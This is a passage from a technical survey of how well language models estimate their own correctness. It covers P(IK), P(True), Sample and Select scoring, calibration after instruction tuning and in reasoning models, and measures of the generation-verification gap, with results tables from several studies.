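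The labels can mislead when a question has many correct answers. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, suggested the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks integers at random is right about 75% of the time, so it appears to "know" the answer.

The table gives the results for the 52B model. The AUROC here is for separating questions on which more than half of the 30 samples were right from the rest. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25.

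| Tested on | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier score | AUROC, trained on all tasks except GSM8K | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |

Training on trivia alone transferred very unevenly to other tasks. The model's ranking was even better on arithmetic problems than on trivia questions. On Lambada, however, the ranking was not much better than guessing and the probabilities were worse than a constant 0.5, because the model gave uniformly low scores. Training on Lambada itself fixed this.

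P(IK) changed with the context in the prompt, although the model had not been trained for this. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when the prompt also contained a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Hints towards the solution of a word problem raised P(IK) too. Wrong hints also raised it, but by less than good ones.

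A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy for any model. To test this, the researchers trained P(IK) in two 12B models, A and B, that had learned from different text. Only A was right on 650 trivia questions, and only B was right on 826. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. B's average was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Both models predicted A's successes equally well (AUROC 0.863), but B predicted its own better than A did (0.872 against 0.846). The models showed some self-knowledge, but the gaps are small, and P(IK) probably reflected mostly how difficult the question was. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied the related ability to recognise questions that have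 no definite answer.

### Why likelihood ranks answers badly

A system that declines to answer its least reliable questions needs a score that ranks answers across questions. The cheapest candidate is the likelihood of the answer itself, since the model computes it anyway. Ren and colleagues write it as

log p(y|x) = Σₜ log p(yᵗ | x, y¹ … yᵗ⁻¹),

where x is the question and y¹, y² and so on are the tokens of the answer. Each further token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long answers score low whether or not they are true. At a probability of 0.9 per token, for example, an answer of 20 tokens has a likelihood of only 0.12. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes most of this effect, but the score still depends on how common the wording is.

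Ren and colleagues tested these scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, mainly using Google's PaLM-2 Large. The AUROC was 39.80% for the plain likelihood, which is worse than guessing, and 50.09% with the correction for length. (They call this measure calibration-AUC, but it only concerns ranking.) The choice of test may partly explain the very low figure, because a popular misconception is a likely continuation of the question and so tends to get a high likelihood score. Likelihood could do better on questions that don't invite a misconception.

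### Selecting an answer and scoring it

Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration when models answered with a single letter. To make use of this, Ren and colleagues proposed turning an open question into a multiple-choice or True/False question about the model's own samples. For each question, they sampled four answers and removed duplicates.

In the method they call Sample and Select, the prompt lists the samples with letters and the model picks one. The score of answer i is

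log p(cᵢ | x, {cy}),

where cᵢ is its letter and {cy} is the lettered list. They identify three weaknesses. The score can change with the order of the list. It also suffers when several answers are true, because the model spreads its probability over them. A question with two true samples may give each about 0.5 and so look less certain than a question with one. And if all the samples are false, the model must still pick one, and may do so with high probability.

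Order turned out to matter little. Averaging over all possible orders, of which there are 24 for four answers, moved accuracy from 58.26% to 58.87% and the AUROC from 53.17% to 52.13%, so they dropped this expensive step. For the case where no sample is true, they added the option "None of the above" to the list and used its probability with a minus sign as the score of the selected answer:

−p(c_nota | x, {cy} with "None of the above").

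Their other method, Sample and Eval, evaluates one answer at a time and uses p(Yes | x, yᵢ) as the score. This is essentially P(True), except that the question is whether the answer is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a true but unhelpful answer could get a "No".

The hybrid uses each method for the job that suits it. Comparing answers side by side helps in choosing one, so Sample and Select picks the answer ŷ with the most probable letter. Its score depends on which other samples happened to be on the list, however, which makes it a poor basis for comparing different questions. The program discards that score and asks about ŷ separately:

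s = p(Yes | x, ŷ) − p(c_nota | x, {cy} with "None of the above").

For example, if p(Yes) is 0.7 and "None of the above" gets 0.4, the score is 0.3. The score can be negative, so it isn't a probability, but it is useful for ranking.

The table gives accuracy and AUROC on TruthfulQA, in per cent. GPT-3 is an OpenAI model, here in the version text-davinci-003.

| Score | PaLM-2 accuracy | PaLM-2 AUROC | GPT-3 accuracy | GPT-3 AUROC |
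|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 48.23 | 39.80 | 67.19 | 40.50 |
| Likelihood, corrected for length | 52.75 | 50.09 | 67.19 | 42.06 |
| Sample and Select | 58.26 | 53.17 | 72.24 | 47.97 |
| Sample and Select with "None of the above" | 58.13 | 72.59 | – | – |
| Sample and Eval | 59.12 | 73.79 | 67.83 | 48.47 |
| Sample and Eval, other samples shown | 59.00 | 68.78 | 68.48 | 51.36 |
| Hybrid | 58.26 | 73.76 | 72.24 | 51.66 |
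| Hybrid with "None of the above" | 58.14 | 75.34 | – | – |

For PaLM-2, asking the model about its answer works far better than using the answer's likelihood, and further refinements add much less. The full hybrid ranks answers 1.5 points better than plain Sample and Eval but is one point less accurate. Their accuracy averaged over all possible rates of declining to answer is practically equal, at 58.10% and 58.19%.

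GPT-3's best AUROC is 51.66%, which is indistinguishable from chance because an AUROC near 50% has a sampling error of about 2 points with 817 questions. The lack of a "None of the above" option can't explain this result, since PaLM-2 reached 73.76% without it. Ren and colleagues could not test the option on GPT-3 because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. GPT-3 also answered more accurately than PaLM-2. Choosing among its own samples raised its accuracy from 67% to 72%, but its scores did not separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The study tested two models and got opposite results, so it supports the claim that self-evaluation can work, but not that it usually does.

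Showing the other samples lowered PaLM-2's AUROC from 73.79% to 68.78%, whereas it had helped in the 2022 study. This may be because Kadavath and colleagues left repeated answers in, so the list showed which answer was most common, while Ren and colleagues removed the repeats.

They also tried summaries of Reddit posts. None of the scores ranked these well, with AUROCs from 46.65% to 55.19%. The full hybrid scored 52.05%, slightly below the length-corrected likelihood at 53.20%. Labelling errors may partly explain these results, because a separate model labelled the summaries and it predicted human ratings correctly only 71% of the time. The corresponding figure for TruthfulQA was 90–95%.

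*Robots That Ask For Help*, published the same year by a different group led by Allen Ren, is easy to confuse with this work because the lead authors share a surname and the methods are similar. A language model chooses among possible plans for a robot, including "an option not listed here", and the robot asks a person for clarification when it is too uncertain. Jie Ren and colleagues cite the paper as a similar idea applied to robot planning. They add the analysis of position and of several true answers, and the hybrid.

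### Why "none of the above" hurt in one study and helped in the other

Adding a "None of the above" option to Sample and Select raised PaLM-2's AUROC by 19 points. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found that the same option worsened both accuracy and calibration. The two results are compatible because the studies used the option differently.

In the 2022 study, "none of the above" replaced one of the original options, so it was the correct answer whenever the removed option had been correct. The 52B model gave it too little probability and got some of these questions wrong. Ren and colleagues added "none of the above" to a complete list of options and never allowed it to be the final answer, so it could hardly affect accuracy. They used its probability only to rank questions.

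A bias against an option can stop a model from choosing it without changing how the option's probability ranks across questions. Suppose a model gives "none of the above" a probability of 2% whenever the list contains a correct answer and 8% whenever it doesn't. The model will never choose the option, so it will be wrong whenever the option is correct. Its probabilities are also badly calibrated. But they perfectly identify the lists in which all the samples are wrong, since 8% always ranks above 2%. Differences between the models may also have contributed, but the explanation doesn't require them.

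### After instruction tuning

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually includes instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow requests, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes responses that people prefer more likely. Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined RLHF versions of their models, which at first looked very badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which evens out the model's probabilities, largely corrected the calibration on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

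Later work confirms that post-training causes much of the problem, and that the kind of training matters. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured how well models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were calibrated over the meanings of their answers. Even the smallest base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. A model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses was significantly miscalibrated, while one trained only to imitate example responses stayed closer to the base model. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar contrast for the small model Qwen3-4B, in which training on example responses restored calibration that reinforcement learning had degraded.

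Papers on this subject usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence is off by 10 points on average.

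After instruction tuning, a model's confidence also depends on how the prompt presents the candidate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model gives its confidence in the same answer, presented either as its own earlier message or as part of the user's message. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident when the answer appears as their own. The 2022 prompt avoids this bias because it doesn't attribute the candidate to anyone, but a follow-up such as "Is your answer correct?" in the same conversation is still open to it.

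Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, used a question of the latter kind. This single-author preprint compares methods of estimating confidence in answers to questions about tables, using instruction-tuned models from 2024 and 2025. The figures below are from the harder of two tests. Stated confidence is a percentage the model writes next to its answer, and agreement is the share of five sampled answers that match the most common one.

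| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of P(True) | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 0.77 | 0.72 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32% | 0.62 | 0.68 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

P(True) carries some information for four of the five models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it is worse than chance, although the model's stated confidence works fairly well. Agreement between samples does better than P(True) in every case where Voss measured it. The two methods aren't quite comparable, because agreement takes five calls to the model instead of two and scores the majority answer, while P(True) scores a single answer. The gap is still large, which raises the question of whether a self-check is worth running when one can simply count repeated answers.

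Self-evaluation can also reduce high confidence in wrong answers while leaving calibration almost unchanged. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a P(True) prompt cut the share of wrong answers given with high confidence from 88.5% to 39.7%, but the ECE only fell from 0.357 to 0.340, presumably because the prompt also lowered confidence in correct answers. In the conversations studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), P(True) ranked correct answers well in both turns. It barely moved when the user asked again or agreed, and changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer with a wrong alternative. Asking the same model a second time therefore gives little new information about whether it was right.

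### Reasoning models

P(True) is awkward to use with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Reading the probability of "True" straight after the question gives the model no chance to reason about the candidate answer. Once the model has reasoned, its text already contains a conclusion, and the last token mostly repeats it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with answer letters. After a model has written that the answer should be C, it gives the letter C a probability close to 1, which is little evidence of whether C is right.

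The first method, reading the probability from the next token, can be very inaccurate. Phalod used it to get True/False probabilities from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a small reasoning model, on school science questions. The Brier score was between 0.36 and 0.37, worse than always giving a probability of 0.5. The length-corrected likelihood was even worse, at 0.43.

Most researchers now ask the model to state its confidence. This doesn't require token probabilities, which companies often withhold. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence can be more accurate than token probabilities for instruction-tuned models. But the model usually states its confidence in the same response as its answer, so this isn't a separate check like P(True).

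Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models built on the same base. Each model solved the question, reasoned about its confidence and chose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE than its instruction-tuned counterpart GLM-4 (0.029 against 0.084) and a higher AUROC (0.777 against 0.675). Better answers don't explain the difference, because the two models were nearly equally accurate on TriviaQA, and on another set of factual questions GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 but still had the more reliable confidence.

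Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to the exploring and backtracking in the chain of thought. Calibration improved steadily as the chain went on, and it got significantly worse when they removed the exploring and backtracking. The reasoning models still ranked their answers poorly on difficult material. Their AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.59 on the non-mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a hard multiple-choice test.

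Longer reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort, their confidence rose with more reasoning. Going from low to high effort increased the ECE by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. This is compatible with the average improvement that Yoon and colleagues found, because reasoning can expose many errors and still make the model more certain of those that remain, which are the ones a later self-check has to catch. The benefit isn't universal, either. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between instruction-tuned and reasoning models on short factual questions, and suggests that such questions leave little to reason about.

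Question difficulty strongly affects all these results. Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic problems from the American law school admission test, and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise simply because confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does.

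One experiment varied the difficulty of a fixed task by having models guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, then state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true probability. On average, models stated 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%. The correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The task is unusual because its difficulty is clear from the question, which is seldom true of real questions.

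### The models of 2026

Newer models tend to state their confidence more accurately, but not always. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.069, compared with 0.124 for Opus 4.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 0.086, compared with 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model also from the newer generation, has 0.344. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models.

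How closely the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matches its accuracy depends on the task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. It gave almost all of its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, which makes them hard to rank by confidence. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers over more confidence bands, and its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy.

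The widest gap between predicted and observed success comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the Ultra version of the same model select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then assigned each a probability of success, as in P(IK). These probabilities averaged 61.7%, but the observed success rate was 10.3%. The Brier score was 0.351, whereas a constant forecast of 10% would have scored about 0.09.

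The selection probably explains part of this, because anyone who picks the problems with the highest estimated chance of success will pick many whose estimates are too high. The problems are also unsolved, and Kadavath and colleagues warned in 2022 that their analysis couldn't distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say".

However, models are not always overconfident on hard tasks. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text, which they rarely could. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time and stated an average confidence of 14.9%. When it stated 25% or more, it was right in 76% of cases, so its stated confidence was useful for identifying the few texts it could attribute. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident, with an average confidence of 43% when it was right only 5% of the time.

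## How to measure whether a model recognises better than it generates

Studies disagree on whether language models recognise correct answers better than they generate them, sometimes about the same models on the same test. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare different things. They also define "generation-verification gap" in conflicting ways. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use it for the accuracy gained when a model filters its answers with its own verdicts, so a larger gap means self-verification helps more. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses it for the accuracy lost when a system generates a correct answer but fails to select it, so a larger gap means worse selection.

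### Four measures

The most literal measure is the verdict advantage, which is the accuracy of a model's yes/no verdicts minus the accuracy of its answers. It is hard to interpret because random guessing gets half of the verdicts right but almost none of the open answers. Davidson and colleagues remove this effect of guessing by subtracting the accuracy of a constant verdict. The two abilities are still not on the same scale, because being 10 points above chance on verdicts has no obvious equivalent in answers.

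A fairer comparison lets the model choose among several of its own candidate answers. The choice gain is the accuracy of the chosen answer minus the accuracy of a single sample, so both numbers are answer accuracies. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) calls any positive choice gain a generation-verification gap and takes it to mean that the verifier recognises correct solutions better than the generator produces them. That reading is too strong, because the paper finds such gaps when the "verifier" is a majority vote, which counts matching answers without judging whether they are correct.

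Song and colleagues measure filtering gain, which is the accuracy of the accepted candidates minus the accuracy of all candidates. This is essentially the same as Lu and colleagues' verifier gain. Filtering gain covers all the candidates the verifier accepts, whereas choice gain covers only the one answer returned.

The selection shortfall is coverage minus the accuracy of the selected answer. It is zero only if the system selects a correct candidate whenever there is one. The choice gain and the selection shortfall add up to the headroom, which is coverage minus single-sample accuracy. An experiment can therefore show both a gain and a shortfall, and a paper can emphasise either.

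The table gives all four measures, in percentage points, for three hypothetical verifiers. The program draws eight candidates and returns one at random from those the verifier accepts, or from all eight if the verifier accepts none. All questions are equally hard for the generator.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's accuracy | 30% | 80% | 10% |
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 60% | 5% |
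| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 40% | 5% |
| Verdict advantage | +46 | −20 | +76 |
| Choice gain | +26 | +6 | 0 |
| Filtering gain | +26 | +6 | 0 |
| Selection shortfall | 38 | 14 | 47 |

Verifier C has the largest verdict advantage but is worthless, because it rejects 95% of answers whether they are right or wrong. Its verdicts are 86% accurate only because its generator is nearly always wrong. Verifier B improves its generator's answers even though 40% of its verdicts are wrong, which is twice the generator's own error rate.

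The shortfall also depends on how many candidates the program draws. Verifier A's shortfall is 8 points with two candidates and 38 with eight, although its verdicts are equally good in both cases. The gap grows because coverage keeps rising towards 100%, while the returned answer cannot be more accurate on average than the accepted candidates, 56% of which are correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the same pattern for a program that declines to answer when no candidate passes. The program performs as if the verifier were perfect when it draws few candidates, but its performance hits a ceiling when it draws many.

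*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) recommends separately measuring coverage, the accuracy of the returned answer and conditional selection accuracy. Conditional selection accuracy is how often the system picks a correct candidate when at least one is available. It is 59% for verifier A with eight candidates.

### How good a verdict has to be

Take one question and let the model answer it many times. Let u be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let w be 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Write E for the average over the model's answers. E[u] is then the generator's accuracy on this question and E[w] is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. Answers that are both correct and accepted make up a share E[uw], so the accuracy among accepted answers is E[uw]/E[w]. Subtracting the base accuracy gives

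filtering gain = E[uw]/E[w] − E[u] = (E[uw] − E[u]E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(u, w) / E[w].

If the model is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate f, the covariance is p(1 − p)(a − f). For verifier A this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.126. Dividing by the acceptance rate of 0.48 gives the 26 points in the table.

Filtering therefore raises accuracy whenever the verifier accepts correct answers even slightly more often than wrong ones. This is a weaker requirement than the usual argument for self-verification, which claims that the model judges answers better than it produces them. The identity also holds if w is a graded weight instead of a yes/no verdict. More generally, Song and colleagues state that the gain must be positive if the weights correlate positively with correctness on every question.

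Even a good verifier produces no gain when the factor p(1 − p) is zero, which happens when a model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong. Song and colleagues treat variety among the answers as a precondition for gains, and they saw smaller improvements when they lowered the sampling temperature, which makes answers more alike.

Best-of-N selection needs more care, because the program returns only the highest-scoring candidate. With two candidates, the returned answer is correct if both are correct, or if exactly one is correct and it gets the higher score. The choice gain is then p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the AUROC for answers to that question, so any AUROC above 0.5 helps. With more than two candidates, selection can lower accuracy even when the AUROC is above 0.5. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and all score 0.8, while the wrong answers score 0.9 one time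 in five and 0.1 otherwise. The AUROC is 0.8. Taking the better of two answers raises accuracy from 50% to 65%, and accepting only answers that score above 0.5 gives 83% accuracy among those accepted. Taking the best of 20 lowers accuracy to 12%, because 20 draws usually include a wrong answer that scores 0.9.

### Sorting questions and sorting candidates

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) uses two questions, with ten responses each, to illustrate the difference between ranking questions and ranking responses to the same question. For the first question, nine responses are correct and all ten get a score of 1. For the second, one response is correct and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question.

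If a system answers only when the score is 1, it will be right 90% of the time instead of 50%. The score doesn't help if the system has to answer both questions, because all the candidates for a question have the same score.

The covariance shows the same thing. For a pool of answers to many questions, it splits into two parts:

Cov(u, w) = average covariance within questions + covariance between a question's accuracy and its acceptance rate.

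Selective generation can benefit from covariance between the model's scores and correctness both across and within questions, but choosing between candidate answers to the same question can use only the covariance within questions. When researchers pool accepted answers from a whole test, part of the improvement in accuracy may come from dropping hard questions. This applies to the 2022 finding that answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more accurate than answers overall. That finding is good evidence for using P(True) to decide when to decline to answer, but weaker evidence for using it in best-of-N selection.

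Researchers can isolate the ability to choose between candidates in at least two ways. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* computes an AUROC for each question that has both correct and wrong responses, then averages these with equal weight. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) pairs each correct response with each wrong response to the same question and measures how often the correct one has the higher confidence. Counting pairs gives more weight to questions that the model gets right about half of the time, since these produce the most pairs.

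### Filtering a model's own answers

Song and colleagues filter the answers to each question separately and then average over questions, so a score that tracks only difficulty gets a gain of zero. They define

gap(f) = J(f[w]) − J(f),

where J is accuracy, f is the model's distribution of answers and f[w] is the same distribution after weighting each answer by w. The relative gap divides each question's gain by the room left for improvement:

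relative gap(f) = average over questions of (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

They sampled 128 responses to each question and one verdict on each response. The models were base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, released in 2023 and 2024, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one method, the verifier's score was the probability of "Correct" as the next token, also called P(True). In others, the model gave a verdict or a mark out of ten with a short justification. Another method compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

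On GSM8K's school-level word problems, most models gained a few points. Qwen-2 7B was right 76.4% of the time, and filtering by next-token probability added 4.7 points. The full results for small models are more mixed than Song and colleagues' conclusion that such models cannot improve this way. Qwen-1.5 0.5B made no meaningful gain, but Qwen-2 0.5B gained between 3.4 and 4.6 points with three of the four next-token filters and lost 6.6 points with the other. Filtering by its written verdicts added less than one point. The smallest models mainly lacked the ability to write useful verdicts.

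Next-token verdicts were less reliable in some larger models. Filtering answers by them lowered the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 14B by 5.6 points at one threshold, while written verdicts always helped medium-sized and large models. The methods also caught different errors. Qwen-2 1.5B gained 5.3 points from next-token probabilities, 2.8 from marks out of ten, and 7.7 when an answer had to pass both. The measured gap therefore depends on both the model and how it is asked to judge answers. The reported figures may be slightly too high, because Song and colleagues used the thresholds that worked best in their analysis.

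The best-known result is that the relative gap grows with the amount of computation spent on initial training. The absolute gap does not. For Qwen-2 models with marks out of ten, the figures are:

| Model size | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

Song and colleagues call the growth monotonic and conjecture that it is linear in the logarithm of computation, but their detailed figures include at least one drop, from 6.9% for Qwen-1.5 4B to 5.5% for the 7B model. The trend was not consistent in instruction-tuned models.

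This growth doesn't by itself show that larger models judge better. For one question and yes/no verdicts, the relative gap is 1 − f/E[w]. A better generator produces more correct answers, which raises the acceptance rate E[w], so the relative gap rises even if the verifier's error rates stay fixed. For example, Verifier A's error rates give a relative gap of 38% when the generator is right 30% of the time and 62% when it is right 80% of the time. Cleaner evidence comes from a separate experiment in which larger verifiers from the same family produced larger gaps with the generator held fixed. Larger generators produced smaller gaps when the verifier was held fixed, presumably because their mistakes are harder to spot.

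Filtering gave almost no gain on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, Qwen-2 72B was right 41.5% of the time, and filtering changed this by less than a third of a percentage point. Song and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a model that hasn't learned a fact has nothing to check an answer against. But they used only next-token verdicts here, and the gap could also be small because the model gave much the same answer on every draw. The result doesn't contradict the 2022 findings on trivia, since a model may be able to predict which questions it can answer without being able to choose between its candidate answers. Davidson and colleagues, using a different measure, do find a gap for facts.

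Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, asking them to reason before both answering and judging. Most models gained nothing from filtering, although complexity theory would predict large gains because checking a solution only means looking at 12 groups of four cells. The main exception was Qwen-2 72B, whose accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. Llama-3.1 70B rose from 1.7% to 7.2%, but Llama-3 70B got slightly worse. After seeing the results, Song and colleagues suggested that most models' training data showed people checking mathematics but not Sudoku grids. This fits the argument that an easy checking algorithm helps a model only if the model carries it out.

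Song and colleagues also trained models over several rounds on answers the models themselves had accepted. On GSM8K the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four model sizes. The covariance identity suggests why. As a model learns to produce only answers that it would accept, w becomes nearly constant, so the covariance approaches zero. The remaining errors are then mostly ones that the verifier accepts. Coverage with many samples also fell over the rounds, but not when they replaced the model's verdicts with the true labels.

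About a year later, Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and likewise found that self-verification does not always pay off.

### Choosing from a list of one's own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They had models produce four candidate answers to each question and then, in a new prompt, choose the best one. The generation score is the accuracy of a random candidate, and the discrimination score is the accuracy of the chosen one. The difference, which they call DG-DIFF, is a choice gain. Both scores come from the same four candidates, so they have the same upper and lower limits.

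They tested 14 models on mathematics problems, trivia, TruthfulQA and open-ended instructions. They hypothesised that models are not reliably better at discriminating than at generating, so that DG-DIFF is zero or negative. By their count, a statistical test failed to reject this hypothesis in 54 of 56 comparisons.

Failing to reject a hypothesis does not confirm it. Of the 55 reported differences, 28 are positive, 25 are negative and two are zero. Llama-2 70B's gain of 2.2 points on GSM8K counted as a failure to reject, with a p-value of 0.12. A gain of that size would matter in practice, but the test was too small to establish it. The strongest models, including GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3 70B, gained on nearly every task. Their gains were small, but GPT-4-turbo was already right on 93.6% of the GSM8K problems, so perfect choices could have added at most 6.4 points.

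Five base models appear in the GSM8K results of both this study and that of Song and colleagues. The table compares the models' gains in points.

| Model | Choosing one of four (Jiang and colleagues) | Filtering by written yes/no verdicts (Song and colleagues) | Filtering by next-token probability (Song and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
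| Llama-2 70B | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | −3.6 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

The two studies agree fairly well about which models benefit most, but one finds little or no benefit where the other finds a gain of several points. This may be because the prompts and the models' base accuracies differed. Song and colleagues also averaged over 128 answers per question, which reduces noise, and picked favourable thresholds. Jiang and colleagues' use of a list to choose from seems less important, because they got similar results when they had two models score each candidate separately.

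Invalid replies also lower DG-DIFF, because Jiang and colleagues gave a model the score of its worst candidate whenever it failed to name one of the four options. Such replies were usually rare, but Llama-2 7B produced them on 25.8% of the trivia questions, and its DG-DIFF on that task was −16.9. The invalid replies probably explain part of that loss, but not all of it.

In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced the models' own wrong answers with wrong answers that were easier to reject. On trivia, they used correct answers to other questions. On GSM8K, they multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100. DG-DIFF rose for all the models they tested, and on trivia choosing became far more accurate than generating. The models could reject wrong answers in general but had trouble rejecting their own.

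Jiang and colleagues also tested two older models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, which were first trained to fill in missing passages instead of only predicting the next token. Both gained 4 to 6 points on trivia and TruthfulQA. They suggest that next-token training may favour generating over judging, but caution that these two models also differ from the others in their training data.

### Comparing models with people

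In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) hypothesise that when a model and a person generate equally well, the person understands the material better. People often misread this comparison between models and people as showing that models generate better than they judge.

One experiment compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowd workers on 13 language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article. To measure generation, workers judged whether responses were correct. To measure understanding, the models and the workers had to pick the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13 tasks, at least one model was better than people at generating responses but worse at picking the correct one. Both models showed this pattern on 7 tasks.

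This comparison can't show whether self-verification works, because the models weren't judging their own outputs. People wrote the correct options, and the wrong ones came from existing tests or from the researchers. Comparing models with people also doesn't measure whether selection helps. Selection helps if a model chooses better than a random draw from its own samples, and a model may do much better than that while still choosing less well than a person.

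The image experiments show how much the choice of baseline matters. Midjourney generated the pictures, and separate models matched pictures to descriptions. The matching models were less accurate than people, in line with the hypothesis, but more accurate than the generator. A study that compared judging directly with generating could therefore have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same results.

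In another experiment, West and colleagues had language models write passages and then answer multiple-choice questions about them. The models made frequent errors, even though the experiment used only passages that people had checked. This is closer to self-verification because the text is the model's own. But these questions test reading comprehension, and a model that fails them could still recognise a wrong sum.

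Easy wrong options can greatly inflate a model's measured accuracy as a verifier. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it was correct every time if the other options were about unrelated topics. When they were subtly wrong, its accuracy fell to 19%, while people stayed accurate. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 19% is little guide to how current models would score, but the size of the drop shows how much the difficulty of the wrong options can affect the result.

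### A gain and a shortfall in the same data

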